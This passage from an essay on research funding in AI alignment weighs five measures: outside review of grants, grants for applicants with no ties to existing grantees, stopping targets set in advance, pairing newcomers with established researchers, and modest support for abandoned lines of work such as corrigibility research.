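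A funder can keep most of the insiders' knowledge by asking them for written facts about a proposal and having others decide the final score. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2016, when it sent MIRI's papers to outside technical reviewers. Outside review is slower, though. Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and a panel of outsiders could not have approved Tsimerman's grant in twelve days. Outside review would make sense for large renewals, where the applicant already has money and can wait, while small grants keep the current process.

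The Survival and Flourishing Fund has created a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants. The four it has named include the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. These organisations are themselves part of the alignment field, so the panel may catch individual mistakes without doing much about those common across the field.

### Grants for people with no ties

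A funder could reserve part of its budget for applicants who have never worked for, written with or trained under its existing grantees. This would help most if promising outsiders stay away because they expect established researchers to reject them. The well-cited work of newcomers who entered fields after star scientists died suggests that such outsiders exist, but those newcomers chose when to move, and a typical applicant might do worse.

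Some of this money is already available. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers up to $200,000 to those who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, not counting a newer programme that funds new projects and organisations. The average grant was about $7,200, which is enough to try an idea but not to change career, and far less than Myers's rough estimate of what it takes to move a scientist even slightly. People who apply to BlueDot already want to move, so they should need less persuading, but they still need money to live on while they learn.

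Reading proposals from strangers takes a lot of work. When grantmaking.ai, a project run by Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. The stronger objection is that a fund that excludes people its funders know will back more failures, because a funder who has seen someone work for two years knows things about her that no proposal shows. Those failures will be easy to see, while nobody will notice the good outsiders who never applied to an ordinary fund. Small first grants, with much larger ones for those who do well, would limit the losses and let funders learn about people they don't know.

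### Deciding in advance when to stop

The DeepMind team could act on its results quickly because it had chosen a task on which sparse autoencoders ought to do well. Funders could ask researchers to name such a test, with a date, before funding any large agenda. Chen and colleagues similarly made their agents finalize a written description of each method before anyone saw how it performed.

One missed target usually shouldn't end a programme. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be sound or hopeless, and that a sound one would reach its two-year target 70% of the time and a hopeless one 10%. After one miss, it still has a 25% chance of being sound. After a second, independent miss, the chance is 10%. Waiting for a second miss before stopping would reduce the share of sound programmes a funder ends from 30% to 9%, but the funder would pay for two more years of many hopeless ones.

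Researchers may respond by promising only what they know they can deliver, and the most ambitious theorists may be unable to promise anything. A rigid rule also ignores judgement that took years to acquire. An experienced researcher who can see that a test failed because of a fault in the data should be able to ask for an exception. But she should have to explain it in writing to someone who doesn't depend on the agenda, because people who do will nearly always accept the explanation.

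This is probably the best of the five measures for experimental work, because it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to decide who is too senior or too stubborn. It is less useful for theory, but a theorist can still say which definition or proof she expects to have in two years, and what she would conclude if she didn't have it by then.

### Pairing newcomers with insiders

A newcomer who works with an established researcher could combine a fresh approach with knowledge of what has already failed. The biomedical papers most likely to use new ideas had a junior first author and an experienced last author. Doctoral applicants who changed subject also seemed to face a smaller penalty if they had a letter from someone in the target field, although Xiang and colleagues could not establish this on their main measure.

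MATS already makes such pairs in large numbers, and it reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The figure is encouraging but doesn't measure how much the programme contributed, because MATS accepts only about one applicant in twenty and many of those it accepts would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient is paying for more programmes of this kind, including $50 million over two years for Kairos, which began by supporting university groups.

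The newcomer risks learning to see the field as her mentor does. She depends on him for advice, references and often her next job, so she has good reasons not to tell him that his agenda is a mistake. One remedy is to let her choose the question and have the mentor help her answer it. MATS could also reserve a few places for people from distant fields and judge them without the 0.60 multiplier. Some of those fellows would accomplish little in twelve weeks, and each would take a place from a better-prepared applicant.

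Mentoring takes time from mentors' own research, at least an hour a week for most fellows and often much more. That may be time well spent for mentors whose judgement is hardest to replace. If AI tools take over more of the routine experiments, much of what early specialists know will be useful to others only if they learn it soon.

### A little money for holdouts

Kitcher's and Zollman's models both suggest that a field can benefit from keeping a few people on an approach that most have abandoned. Doing this in alignment would be cheap. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, has paid out about $207,000 in grants and prizes in 2026, roughly 0.01% of what the listed funders expect to give. In its first round, it gave grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. Another organisation, ILIAD, accepts applications for foundational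 theory at any time.

Protecting a neglected line of work has to mean that its funding lasts when opinion changes, and that funding now depends on a few donors. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation to John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable, not his research. Donors are entitled to do this, but it shows how quickly such work can lose support for reasons unrelated to its merits. Grants with a fixed term and written conditions for ending them early would be safer for both sides.

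The main objection to protecting abandoned approaches is that most of them deserved to be abandoned. Young people can join a protected programme because it has money and waste their careers on it, and a theory that needs ten more years is worth little if alignment work can only be useful for the next four. Funders could support the holdout's own work for a few years, but give her no money to recruit students until she meets a target she has set. That would waste some of her ability to teach, but it would limit the harm if supporting her turned out to be a mistake.

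She should also spend part of the time writing down what she knows, including the failures. On one problem, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 29.4% of the gap with their literature survey and 20.7% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Automated researchers give up nothing by picking up a forgotten idea, but they can find it only if someone has described it well enough.
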